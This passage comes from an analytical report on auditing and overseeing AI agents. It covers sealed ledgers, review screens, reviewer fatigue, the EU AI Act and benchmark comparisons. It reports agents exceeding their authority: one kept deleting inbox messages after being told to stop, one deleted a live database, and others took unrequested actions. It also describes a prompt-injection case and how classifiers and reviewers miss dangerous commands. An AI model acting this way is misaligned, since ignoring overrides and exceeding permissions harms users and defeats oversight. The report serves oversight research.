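2. The record is complete, so every refund has an entry.
3. The record is true, so the customer really did return a faulty oven and receive $900.
4. The decision was right, so the shop should have paid.

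A hash chain supports only the first claim, and only against people who can't rebuild the chain. Numbering the entries helps a little with completeness, because a deleted entry leaves a gap. But a refund that never reached the recorder was never numbered, so it leaves no gap. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals for this reason.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses an invented case to show how much more the other claims require. A firm states that "a person approves every external email" from its agent. The firm's policy covers emails with attachments. Before each one is sent, a signed-in person must approve a permission that names the recipient and the file's hash. The agent logs its own actions, an authorisation server logs the permissions, and a mail gateway logs what leaves the firm.

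All three logs are consistent for one email. The person approved the permission at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered the right file to the right recipient four seconds later.

For another email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, and the gateway delivered the file to a press address, but the server has no matching permission. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and its entry about the confirmation may be accurate. An auditor who had only that log might mistake the confirmation for the approval that the policy requires. If the server's log is complete for the period, it shows that nobody gave that approval, and this one email refutes the firm's claim.

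For a third email, the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. Zhao counts that email as undecidable.

Zhao's remedy is to specify four things before anyone looks at the records: the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. This stops the firm from choosing a convenient interpretation afterwards. Even with every record, the auditor can't tell what the person who approved an email understood, or judge from the logs alone whether the policy was good.

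In the mode where a model chooses the steps, Cognitive Core records the model's reason for each choice in the ledger before the step runs. The model therefore can't tailor the reason to the result, but the written reason may still not be what caused the choice. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder logs the proposed action and leaves out raw reasoning, partly because reasoning formats vary between models and some providers may forbid customers to log reasoning. A record of actions is easier to check against other evidence, so a builder who can store only one should probably choose actions.

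### What the arifOS ledger can show

arifOS's documentation describes the limits of its ledger, VAULT999, unusually frankly. It calls the ledger "self-verifiable, not independently attestable". The project can run its own check, but it neither signs the latest hash nor publishes it outside the project. Whoever controls the ledger could rewrite it and pass the check.

The project's checking script reports that the active ledgers are intact and lists two older breaks as historical. Tampering or a harmless software change could have caused those breaks, and a reader can't tell which from the chain alone.

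Each entry contains a hash of the material it covers, along with the actor, the session and references to evidence. The material itself is stored elsewhere, which keeps private data out of the ledger. But if the original disappears, the hash can only confirm a copy that someone else has kept. The project's audit in October 2026 also found that the calls it observed were unsigned, so nothing showed that the agent named in the actor field had made them.

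The ledger may also be incomplete. In the sample session, the agent itself calls the sealing stage after it receives a SEAL verdict. If this were the only way to create a receipt, an agent could avoid leaving one by never calling that stage.

The same audit found that the software had stored holds as "ok: true" in its records of tool calls. The field may have meant only that the judge answered without a technical error. But anyone who used it to count approved actions would include a refund still waiting for a person. The audit found this fault in the call records and does not establish that VAULT999 has it too.

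Sealing an entry like this would preserve the mistake. The software would compute the hash from "ok: true", and the checking program would then test only whether the entry still matched its hash, which it would. If an engineer later changed "true" to "false", the check would fail just as it would after a fraud. The proper correction, which Tallam's design requires, is a new entry that refers to the old one. Both entries then stay on file, but anyone who finds only the original will still be misled.

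It is much better to catch the fault before sealing. Cryptography can't replace a simple test in which a builder submits a refund that the judge must hold, then confirms that the stored entry reads "hold".

### Five conditions for an auditable agent

Nian and colleagues ask what an auditor needs to reach a defensible verdict on something an agent did. They set five conditions and propose ways to measure each.

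| Condition | The auditor's question | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of the necessary fields in each entry |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of phases, such as retries and approvals, in the record; total length of the missing phases |
| Policy checkability | Can the record show whether the action complied? | Share of rules that the record can decide; delay before a violation becomes detectable |
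| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a full chain back to the person who started them; average length of the chain recovered |
| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | Type of protection, from 0 to 3; time needed to verify it |

Most conditions need two measures because either one alone can miss gaps that the other would show. A log might cover 100 per cent of an agent's 50 refunds but omit every amount. A log that covers nine phases out of ten might be missing one step or a thousand.

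Nian and colleagues also prove that if a rule depends on a field the log never captures, no one can tell from the log whether the agent followed the rule, however many entries it has. If a shop requires a manager's approval for refunds over $500 but its log omits amounts, the shop can't check that rule even with a million flawless entries. The proof is simple but useful, because builders can list the fields each rule needs before they design the log.

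The integrity scale is less convincing. Level 0 has no protection, level 1 accepts only additions, level 2 uses a hash chain, and level 3 adds signatures. This ranking does not account for who holds the signing key. An operator that signs with its own key reaches level 3 but can still rewrite and re-sign everything. An unsigned chain would be at level 2 even if an outside auditor received its latest hash every evening, although it would be harder to rewrite unnoticed than the operator's signed record.

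The paper's measurements come from three separate studies, all using tools that the team itself built.

A security scanner reported 617 findings in six open-source agent projects and rated 269 of them critical. About 64 per cent concerned tools that accept unchecked input from a model. These findings are only indirect evidence about auditability, and some may be false alarms. Only 134 were in the scanner's highest confidence tier, and a later version, run on another project, marked 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives.

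The second study is more useful to someone building a pipeline. Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record, blocked all 48 attacks in a selected set. It raised false alarms on 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls and added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, which is negligible next to the seconds a model usually takes. Aegis doesn't record the full chain of responsibility when one agent delegates to another.

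The third study looked at what an investigator can recover without logs. Its method hides a statistical signal in each agent's text that lets someone with the key work out which agent wrote which part. In the main tests, it attributed 82 to 87 per cent of tokens correctly. After the experimenters removed all agent identifiers, it attributed 22 to 24 per cent correctly, against 0 to 4 per cent for other methods. Random guessing among the four to six agents in each run might score about 17 to 25 per cent. The other methods scored far below that, so the measure may be stricter than this comparison implies, but the method is still a poor substitute for keeping logs.

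Nobody has yet measured all five conditions on one deployed system, as Nian and colleagues acknowledge. They also give no guidance on how high each score should be.

### The case for sealing

Most people who might want to alter a record don't control the whole system. Even without an outside anchor, a chain can expose a file corrupted by a faulty backup or an embarrassing approval removed by an employee, provided the employee can't rebuild the chain. If the chain is regularly anchored outside the company, even the directors would risk discovery if they rewrote it. That risk plausibly deters tampering, but this is an inference, because the experiments measured only detection.

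This protection also takes little time and storage. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, recording an event with every layer in place took a median of about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes, compared with about 20 millionths of a second and 272 bytes for plain logging.

Sealed records also let an investigator replay decisions. If a decision came from fixed rules, the investigator can run the recorded request through the same version of the policy and check whether the answer is the same. The investigator can then try a corrected rule on the old cases to see which decisions would change. Replay works less well for a model's decision, because the model may answer differently the second time.

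A decision can be replayed only if the record contains every input that affected it. Tallam argues that the delegation chain, the action and the policy clauses are enough to reproduce a decision. But Tallam's decision procedure also uses the session's state, such as whether the agent has already read a confidential file, and the record as defined has no field for that state. An investigator would have to reconstruct it from earlier entries, which may be missing. Storing the relevant state with each decision would solve this.

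Replaying a decision also requires keeping its inputs, which can conflict with a duty to delete personal data. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may do, offers a partial solution. Its chain covers a fingerprint of the data and the decision, so the operator can erase the encrypted data without breaking the chain. An auditor can still verify that a decision was made and what it was, but can't see the data behind it or replay it.

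Sealing is most valuable after serious harm. Suppose a coding agent deletes a company's live database. The company needs to know which command ran, which rule allowed it, whether a person approved it and who gave the agent its authority. Tallam's record includes everyone in the chain of delegation, so investigators can look beyond the last agent that acted.

Separate fields for these facts also make the relevant entries easier to find. In one of Bindschaedler and colleagues' staged incidents, a text search of an ordinary log for the rule check returned 79 entries, only one of which was relevant, while a search by field in the structured record returned only the right one. The improvement came from the fields and would have been the same without hashes. Hashes matter when the person an entry implicates could otherwise have edited it.

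## When does sending a case to a person add oversight?

A human reviewer has to meet the same four conditions as any other check. She may lack the information she needs or repeat the pipeline's mistake, yet builders often treat her decision as a final safeguard that makes up for weaknesses in every earlier step. A sealed record can show that a manager approved a $900 refund, but not whether she could have noticed a bad one.

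### Approval, sampling and override

People can review an agent's work before it takes effect, after it takes effect, or while it is happening.

| Form of review | What the reviewer receives | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before the action | The proposed action, with whatever evidence the screen includes | The action waits, or the request expires |
| Sampling afterwards | A selection of finished cases | The decisions stand, and nobody learns how many were wrong |
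| Right to override | A view of the work in progress, or a decision to reverse | The agent carries on |

Casper and Mindermann describe two forms of approval in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. In one, the user confirms or rejects the proposed action. In the other, control returns to a person who can change the details or add context. The second is more useful if the refund should have been $90, because a reviewer who can only confirm or reject has to reject the action and hope for a better proposal.

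A builder also has to decide what happens when no reviewer responds. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an automated check can block risky commands, and after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software asks the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that if the agent is running without a screen, so nobody can answer, the software ends the process. This is a safe default for code. But a patient may go without treatment while an insurance appeal waits for review, so a hold there needs a deadline and a substitute reviewer. In arifOS, one person makes the final decision, and the project's succession plan is still a draft.

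Sampling finds errors too late to prevent them, and a random 10 per cent sample will on average contain only a tenth of all errors. It is mainly useful for estimating how often unflagged decisions are wrong, so it suits small decisions that someone can reverse, such as those in Cognitive Core's SPOT_CHECK tier.

An override works only if someone is watching and the software follows the command. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

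### Two hundred cases and ten hours

Suppose a pipeline holds 200 cases a day for human review, and each needs 12 minutes. That is 40 hours of work a day. If the reviewers have 10 hours a day between them, they can give each case 3 minutes. They could instead spend the full 12 minutes on 50 cases, but then the backlog would grow by 150 cases a day.

Now suppose 20 of the 200 cases are wrong, and that a reviewer catches 80 per cent of errors when spending 12 minutes on a case but only 30 per cent when spending 3. Reviewers who spend 3 minutes on each of the 200 cases would catch 6 errors. If the router held only 50 cases, and those included 15 of the 20 errors, reviewers who spent 12 minutes on each would catch 12, even though 5 errors never reached them. But if the router picked the 50 cases at random, they would contain about 5 errors, and the reviewers would catch only 4. Holding fewer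 cases is therefore safer only if the router is good at choosing the ones that are wrong.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by modelling reviewers who tire. In its model, a system that sends a person 500 actions a day can be less safe than one that sends five. The result does not come from measurements of real reviewers.

There is some human evidence that time matters. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code was wrong but still passed the checks provided. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks in which they dealt with the fault and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. But repairing code also takes time, so the difference doesn't show how much longer they spent examining the code.

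### What people overlook in a convincing explanation

Reviewers may also defer to the system they are supposed to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. A pipeline that explains its decisions might reduce this bias, since the reviewer can examine the reasoning.

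*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people spot errors in an AI model's reasoning. The study recruited 800 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker saw one picture with a short text about a moral situation, an AI model's verdict on whether the conduct was acceptable, and the reasoning behind it. Some of the reasoning was sound. The rest had one planted flaw: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. The workers said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

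| Reasoning | Workers who reported an error | Average trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| No planted flaw | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Workers missed about three in five of the omissions. To notice an omission, unlike a contradiction, the reader has to think of something that isn't on the page. Omissions were also the most common flaw Park and colleagues found in reasoning that six models had written without planted errors. When the same six models acted as judges, omissions were the hardest flaw for them to detect. A person who reviews a model judge's work may therefore share its most important weakness.

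Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the explanations. Workers reported errors in 50.4 per cent of cases when the wording was hedged, 47.0 per cent when it was neutral and 40.5 per cent when it was confident. Their trust ratings hardly changed, at 2.56, 2.70 and 2.70. Confident wording seems to have made people less critical without increasing the trust they reported, so asking reviewers how much they trust a system won't reveal the problem. But the tone figures average 46 per cent, well below the 58 per cent average for the three flawed types of explanation, so they appear to include the sound explanations too. Some of the drop may therefore be due to fewer false alarms.

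Park and colleagues' workers were strangers with nothing at stake, which may exaggerate the bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Those four all used experts on tasks from their own field, and the studies that did find bias in such settings found much less of it. An experienced nurse reviewing insurance appeals might well do better than Park and colleagues' workers, at least if she has enough time.

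### Approval fatigue among people who use agents

Approval fatigue is the habit of clicking "approve" without paying much attention after many similar requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of permission requests in Claude Code. This figure alone is only weak evidence of approval fatigue, since most commands are harmless. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do object when they can judge the question.

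Anthropic also commissioned a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

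These testers had a false acceptance rate of 86 per cent, in the terms used for model judges. If they approved safe commands as often as ordinary users approve requests, an approval would multiply the odds that a command was safe by only 0.97 ÷ 0.864, or about 1.1.

Requiring approval from both the classifier and the testers would also have added little, raising the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through (about 5 per cent), compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked (about 15 per cent). The commands that got past the classifier were therefore also harder for people to catch.

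Anthropic published these results to support making the classifier the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands they refused. Willison agrees that automated review is better than constant requests, but points out that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands still got through. Anthropic still recommends that people review the actions for high-stakes changes to live systems.

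Yan studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying airport lounge access.

| Permission design | Unrequested actions approved when asked | Unrequested actions blocked overall |
|---|---|---|
| The person decides on every action | 40.3% | 59.6% |
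| A model clears some actions and asks about the rest | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| The person sets standing rules in advance | 66.8% | 39.6% |

Participants with standing rules chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them, even though the rules should have reduced their burden by settling cases in advance. They approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions, more than the other participants did, and it isn't clear why. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel protected. Participants reported a high sense of control under all three designs, so that feeling didn't indicate how much they blocked.

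Some of those approvals were probably not mistakes. When people decided on every action, 88 per cent allowed the agent to call the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome.

Frequent requests also lead people to turn review off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, the agent had automatic approval. In 31, the request gave the user too little information, for example by showing a command without its effect on the files. Attackers could also wear reviewers down deliberately, and Casper and Mindermann cite a warning from Google DeepMind about such attacks.

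A visible failure can restore reviewers' attention, but perhaps not for long. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants resolved only 28 of the 71 hidden faults, and they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases they missed. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one trouble-free task separated the two. These numbers are small, but they give reason to doubt that a reviewer who sees one bad case a week would catch it.

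### Which changes to the review screen help?

Even an attentive reviewer can miss a problem if the approval screen shows too little. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A malicious note in a supplier's document leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a person who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

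Hossain and colleagues tested four screens on 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, original instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
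| Same information, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

An approval multiplied the odds that a request was safe by about 1.7 when reviewers saw the short description and by about 3.6 when they saw the last screen. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The last screen added a sentence such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", with links to the events behind it. A further gain from this addition is plausible but uncertain. After adjustment, its effect could range from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. The last screen did not help when the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps.

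Even the best screen let through about a quarter of the unsafe requests. In real use, far fewer than half of requests would be unsafe, and that rarity may make people less alert.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, had less success. They redesigned the record of an agent's web research to list the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, each linked to the relevant step. Twelve employees of a large technology company used both the old and the new version. Identifying a wrong answer took them an average of 230 seconds with the new version and 271 with the old. But overall accuracy rose only from 73 to 77 per cent, which could easily be chance. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident on average with the new version (4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6).

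The difference between the two designs may lie in where the facts came from. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues based the requirement list on the agent's reasoning, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the reviewer saw a green tick. Hossain and colleagues' design takes its facts from a separate program that records what the agent does. A separate record seems better for a pipeline, although neither study tested this difference directly.

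More information can also divide a reviewer's attention. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), human supervision reduced agents' exposure to manipulative websites, largely because people stopped tasks when something looked odd. But several participants often missed actions while switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions.

### What exactly did the person approve?

Suppose a manager approves a $900 refund to one customer, and the software records only the word "approved". Even if the manager was right to approve that refund, the agent could then change the amount to $1,900, send the money to another account, or use the approval twice.

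To prevent this, an approval has to cover one exact action, so the manager should sign a hash of the action's full details with her own key. Just before paying, the enforcement point recomputes the hash and refuses the payment if any detail has changed.

arifOS's documentation describes a stronger version, in which the signature covers three things: a hash of the transaction, a hash of the system's state, and a nonce, which is a number that the system accepts only once. The nonce stops the agent from reusing the approval. The state hash helps if another employee pays the same refund while the request is waiting, because the approval no longer matches the situation. It should cover only the relevant records, or any unrelated change would cancel the approval.

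The arifOS project has drafted this design but not built it, so its acknowledgement of an irreversible action is still not cryptographically linked to the transaction. As a result, arifOS can hold an action for a person to review but cannot later prove that a person released it.

The hash also has to cover whatever determines the action's effect. If a user approves the command "python3 setup.py", someone can change the script it runs without changing the command. An approval to send "report.csv" should cover the file's contents as well as its name.

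Agents and automated checks may also interpret an earlier approval too broadly. In Anthropic's test, its classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" is asking for a tidier code change and hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

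Refusals can be ambiguous too. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). They recommend that tools let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. Otherwise, an agent refused permission to delete a table with one command might reasonably try another. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may just have been tired.

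### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. A shop's refund agent would probably not fall in that class.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it performs in use. The article doesn't require a hash chain or any other particular protection against tampering.

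Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use, with measures that fit its risks, its autonomy and its context. As far as is appropriate, the people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
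- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure

This is mainly a right to override, and Article 14 doesn't generally require approval before each action. It is stricter about identifying people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The article sets no minimum review time or detection rate, though one could argue that three minutes per case doesn't allow "effective" oversight.

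A 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

### A safeguard, or someone to blame?

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) treats human oversight as one of the main ways to keep an agent doing what its user wants, and generally recommends a preview, confirmation or explicit approval for high-impact actions. There is a good case for this, since a manager can ring the customer, remember a similar fraud from last year or ask a colleague, and the pipeline may be unable to do any of these. A hold also gives her time to act before the money leaves, which helps when the pipeline detects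 a problem but can't repair it, as in Rahman's experiment.

The opposing view is that a hold often only shifts the blame to the reviewer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users have to pursue their own goals while checking the agent's accuracy, judging its safety and foreseeing the consequences. They are also more likely to agree with a decision if they see it before forming their own. A reviewer with three minutes and a one-sentence summary can't really check the case, but the sealed record will still show that she approved it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues call the result of such review an "illusion of accountability".

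For frequent, routine requests, the evidence supports the critics. The argument for holds is stronger when they are rare, the stakes are high and the reviewer has expertise and her own sources of information, but this is less well tested. None of these experiments studied professionals deciding real held cases under normal working conditions.

A company can test its reviewers the way it would test a model judge, by adding known errors to the queue and counting how many they approve. It should also record what each reviewer saw, how long she had and how many other cases she handled that day. If reviewers approve most of the planted errors, the company should first check what the screen shows them and how heavy their workload is, because a new reviewer under the same conditions would probably do no better.

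## Do staged pipelines do better than simpler systems?

A builder could replace a pipeline with one longer prompt, several runs of the same prompt followed by a vote, or a single agent with a few coded limits. A pipeline is worth its extra steps if it gets more cases right or if fewer of its wrong decisions take effect. There is little direct evidence on Cognitive Core and arifOS. Cognitive Core has a benchmark of 11 cases, and arifOS has no published comparison. Experiments that gave one agent and several agents the same amount of computation provide better evidence on whether dividing the work helps.

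### Eleven insurance appeals

Seck chose 11 appeals from a set of 26 to expose the failures that Cognitive Core was designed to prevent, such as approving treatment by default or overlooking a defective refusal notice. He included some cases he knew to be hard. He also wanted a balance of the four possible decisions, because if 65 per cent of the refusals in a set should be overturned, a system that always overturned refusals would score 65 per cent.

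The two simpler systems ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the same case files and source documents as Cognitive Core. Seck's version of ReAct uses a single model call. Plan-and-Solve, a prompting method from 2023, uses two calls, one to write a plan with a decision tree and one to carry it out.

| Case | Correct decision | Cognitive Core | Review tier | ReAct | Plan-and-Solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
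| A001 | Overturn | Right | SPOT_CHECK | Right | Right |
| B004 | Overturn | Right | SPOT_CHECK | Right | Right |
| G005 | Overturn | Right | SPOT_CHECK | Right | Right |
| C004 | Uphold | Right | SPOT_CHECK | Wrong (overturn) | Wrong (overturn) |
| G004 | Uphold | Right | HOLD | Wrong (remand) | Wrong (overturn) |
| D001 | Remand | Right | GATE | Right | Right |
| D003 | Remand | Right | GATE | Right | Wrong (partial) |
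| B001 | Partial | Wrong (overturn) | GATE | Wrong (overturn) | Wrong (overturn) |
| E001 | Partial | Right | GATE | Wrong (overturn) | Wrong (overturn) |
| C003 | Remand | Right | GATE | Wrong (overturn) | Wrong (overturn) |
| G003 | Uphold | Wrong (remand) | GATE | Wrong (overturn) | Wrong (overturn) |
| **Total right, counting the rows** | | **9** | | **5** | **4** |
| **Total right, according to Seck** | | **10** | | **6** | **5** |

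All three of Seck's totals are one too high. His text describes both B001 and G003 as errors by Cognitive Core, which leaves nine right answers. He also says that the system reached the correct partial decision on B001, which would fit a total of ten. For the two simpler systems, the discrepancy comes from C003, which the table marks as wrong for both but his lists of their errors omit. The accuracy figures should therefore be 82, 45 and 36 per cent, instead of 91, 55 and 45.

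The correction doesn't change Cognitive Core's lead of four cases over ReAct and five over Plan-and-Solve, but these numbers are very small. Cognitive Core was right in four cases that ReAct got wrong, and the reverse never happened. If each of those four cases had been equally likely to favour either system, one system would have won all four about one time in eight. For the five cases that separate Cognitive Core from Plan-and-Solve, the chance is one in sixteen. Seck acknowledges that 11 cases are too few for statistical confidence in the accuracy figures.

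The choice of cases also widens the gap. All three systems got the three "overturn" cases right, so the whole difference comes from the other eight. If each system kept its success rate on each type of case, but 65 per cent of the refusals should be overturned, Cognitive Core would score about 91 per cent and ReAct about 74, which would cut the lead roughly in half.

Plan-and-Solve is a small staged pipeline, and it did slightly worse than the single call. In case C004, its first call correctly found that the patient didn't meet the insurer's criteria, but its second call overturned the refusal anyway. Seck concludes that more planning can't fix the tendency to approve and that the problem needs a different architecture. That may be too broad a conclusion from one model, especially since a few lines of code could have compared the finding with the decision.

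### Could the simpler systems ask for help?

Seck considers silent errors, meaning those that escaped review, more important than the accuracy scores. He reports none for Cognitive Core, five for ReAct and six for Plan-and-Solve. Including C003 raises the counts to six for ReAct and seven for Plan-and-Solve.

However, he gave the simpler systems no way to flag a case. Their prompts offered only the four possible decisions on an appeal, and the surrounding software didn't send doubtful answers to a person. (A remand goes back to the insurer, so it isn't a request for review.) Every error they made was therefore bound to be silent. The comparison shows that only a system with a review stage sends any errors to review, which was already clear.

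Cognitive Core also sent a lot of cases to review. By the table, six went to GATE and one to HOLD, so a person had to approve 7 of the 11 decisions. If someone had picked seven cases at random, the chance of including both errors would have been:

(7 ÷ 11) × (6 ÷ 10) ≈ 0.38

So a router that assigned cases at random would have achieved "zero silent errors" about 38 per cent of the time. In his discussion of the results, Seck puts G004 under SPOT_CHECK, which would leave six cases for mandatory review and reduce the chance to about 27 per cent.

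The same amount of random review would also have helped the simpler systems. If people had reviewed seven of ReAct's decisions at random and corrected every error they saw, about two of its six errors would have remained on average. For Plan-and-Solve, two to three of its seven errors would have remained. Cognitive Core would still have done better, but by much less than the headline figures suggest. These estimates are optimistic for all three systems because human reviewers often miss errors.

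Cognitive Core released only four decisions without mandatory review. All four were correct, but three of them were the cases that every system got right. This is weak evidence that Cognitive Core can identify which decisions are safe to release. Even if half of the decisions it released were wrong, it would get four in a row right about 6 per cent of the time.

The tiers show some encouraging signs. Govern held G003 because the challenge step had flagged possible deference to a doctor's urgent language, and it held B001 after two failed challenges. Both are sensible reasons to hold a decision, and random routing wouldn't take them into account. But the benchmark is too small to show how often such warnings identify wrong decisions.

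### What the extra steps cost

Seck reports times for four of the appeals and for one case from a second application, which assesses requests to change loan terms.

| System | Steps | Time per case |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1 | 12 to 60 seconds |
| Plan-and-Solve | 2 | 57 to 83 seconds |
| Cognitive Core, appeals | 13 to 15 | 5 min 25 s to 8 min 10 s |
| Cognitive Core, loan case | 19 | 10 min 50 s |

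The fastest of these appeals took more than five times as long as ReAct's slowest run. This delay hardly matters for an insurance appeal, which would otherwise wait for a person, but would be hard to accept in a live conversation with a customer.

Cognitive Core used more computation than the simpler systems, which makes the accuracy result harder to interpret. It made at least 13 model calls per case, and its configuration assigns four of its operations to what Seck calls a "higher-capability model". Seck defends the simpler systems as what a team without a specialised framework would build. The comparison is a fair test of whether Cognitive Core does better than one or two prompts. But it can't show whether the separate stages, the extra calls or the better model produced the improvement, and Seck reports no test in which he removed a stage.

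A fair comparison would give both systems the same models, roughly the same computation and the same number of human reviews. For example, a builder could run the ReAct prompt 13 times on each case, take the most common answer and send the seven cases with the most disagreement to a person. The prompt should also allow "undecided" as an answer. Someone who didn't design either system should supply cases that reflect the usual mix of appeals. If Cognitive Core still let fewer errors through, there would be much stronger reason to credit the stages.

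### What arifOS has published

arifOS has no published comparison with a simpler system, as its documentation openly states. Its self-reported score of 12 floors out of 13 is no substitute for one, and neither is the audit of 11 October 2026, which found 2 floors passing, 4 failing and 7 unmeasured. Alongside its score, the running software described its overall state as "degraded". The failures in the audit included the floors for truth and auditability.

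A system's report on itself is weaker evidence than a separate examination, but the project also keeps the records of its "independent" audit in its own files. An outside researcher has been examining the project's security since August and has so far reported three weaknesses. The project has added fixes or safeguards for them.

The arifOS project also discloses that a scan of the software it runs on found 11 critical and 94 high-severity known vulnerabilities still open. In tests of identity and authority, 34 failed and 321 passed. The project also says that it has no production customer to point to and that no stranger has reproduced its demonstration without help.

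The project deserves credit for publishing all this and for warning readers that "unmeasured is not pass". Without the audit, an outsider would have seen only the score of 12 out of 13. But this openness isn't evidence that the system works. The best evidence is that arifOS stopped one unauthorised change and that tampered permission tokens failed at three checkpoints. A spending limit inside the payment program would also have stopped the oversized refund in the project's demonstration. To show that arifOS adds something, the project would have to run the same agent on the same requests, first with arifOS and then with a short list of coded limits instead, and count the harmful actions each allowed and the harmless ones each blocked.

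### Why one agent can beat several

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect dividing the work to lose something. Suppose one agent has all the material relevant to a question, which they call the context. In a pipeline, a later stage receives only a message that an earlier stage wrote from that context. The message can't contain more information about the answer than the context did:

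information about the answer in the context ≥ information about the answer in the message

This is known as the data processing inequality. A single agent could write the same message to itself and then reason exactly as the later stage would, so the best possible single agent can't do worse than the pipeline.

The argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of its context and that the later stage has no other source of information. Real models don't use their context perfectly, especially when it is long or misleading. And if the judge looks up a bank record that the worker never saw, the inequality no longer rules out an improvement. The theory therefore counts against stages that only pass text along, but not against a check with its own evidence.

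The experiments used questions that require several facts, with the same limit on reasoning tokens for each design. In the sequential design, which was the closest to a staged pipeline, a planner divided the question into steps, workers handled them in turn and a final call combined the results. Averaged over four models and two sets of questions, the single agent got 41.8 per cent right with a limit of 1,000 tokens, and the sequential design got 37.9 per cent. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, the figures were 42.6 and 38.7 per cent. Designs in which agents debated or took different roles nearly caught up with the single agent at the higher limit.

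With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the harder set, the pipeline correctly answered 72 questions that the single agent missed, and the single agent correctly answered 124 that the pipeline missed. On 23 of those 124, the pipeline wrote down the correct answer during its reasoning but did not give it as its final answer.

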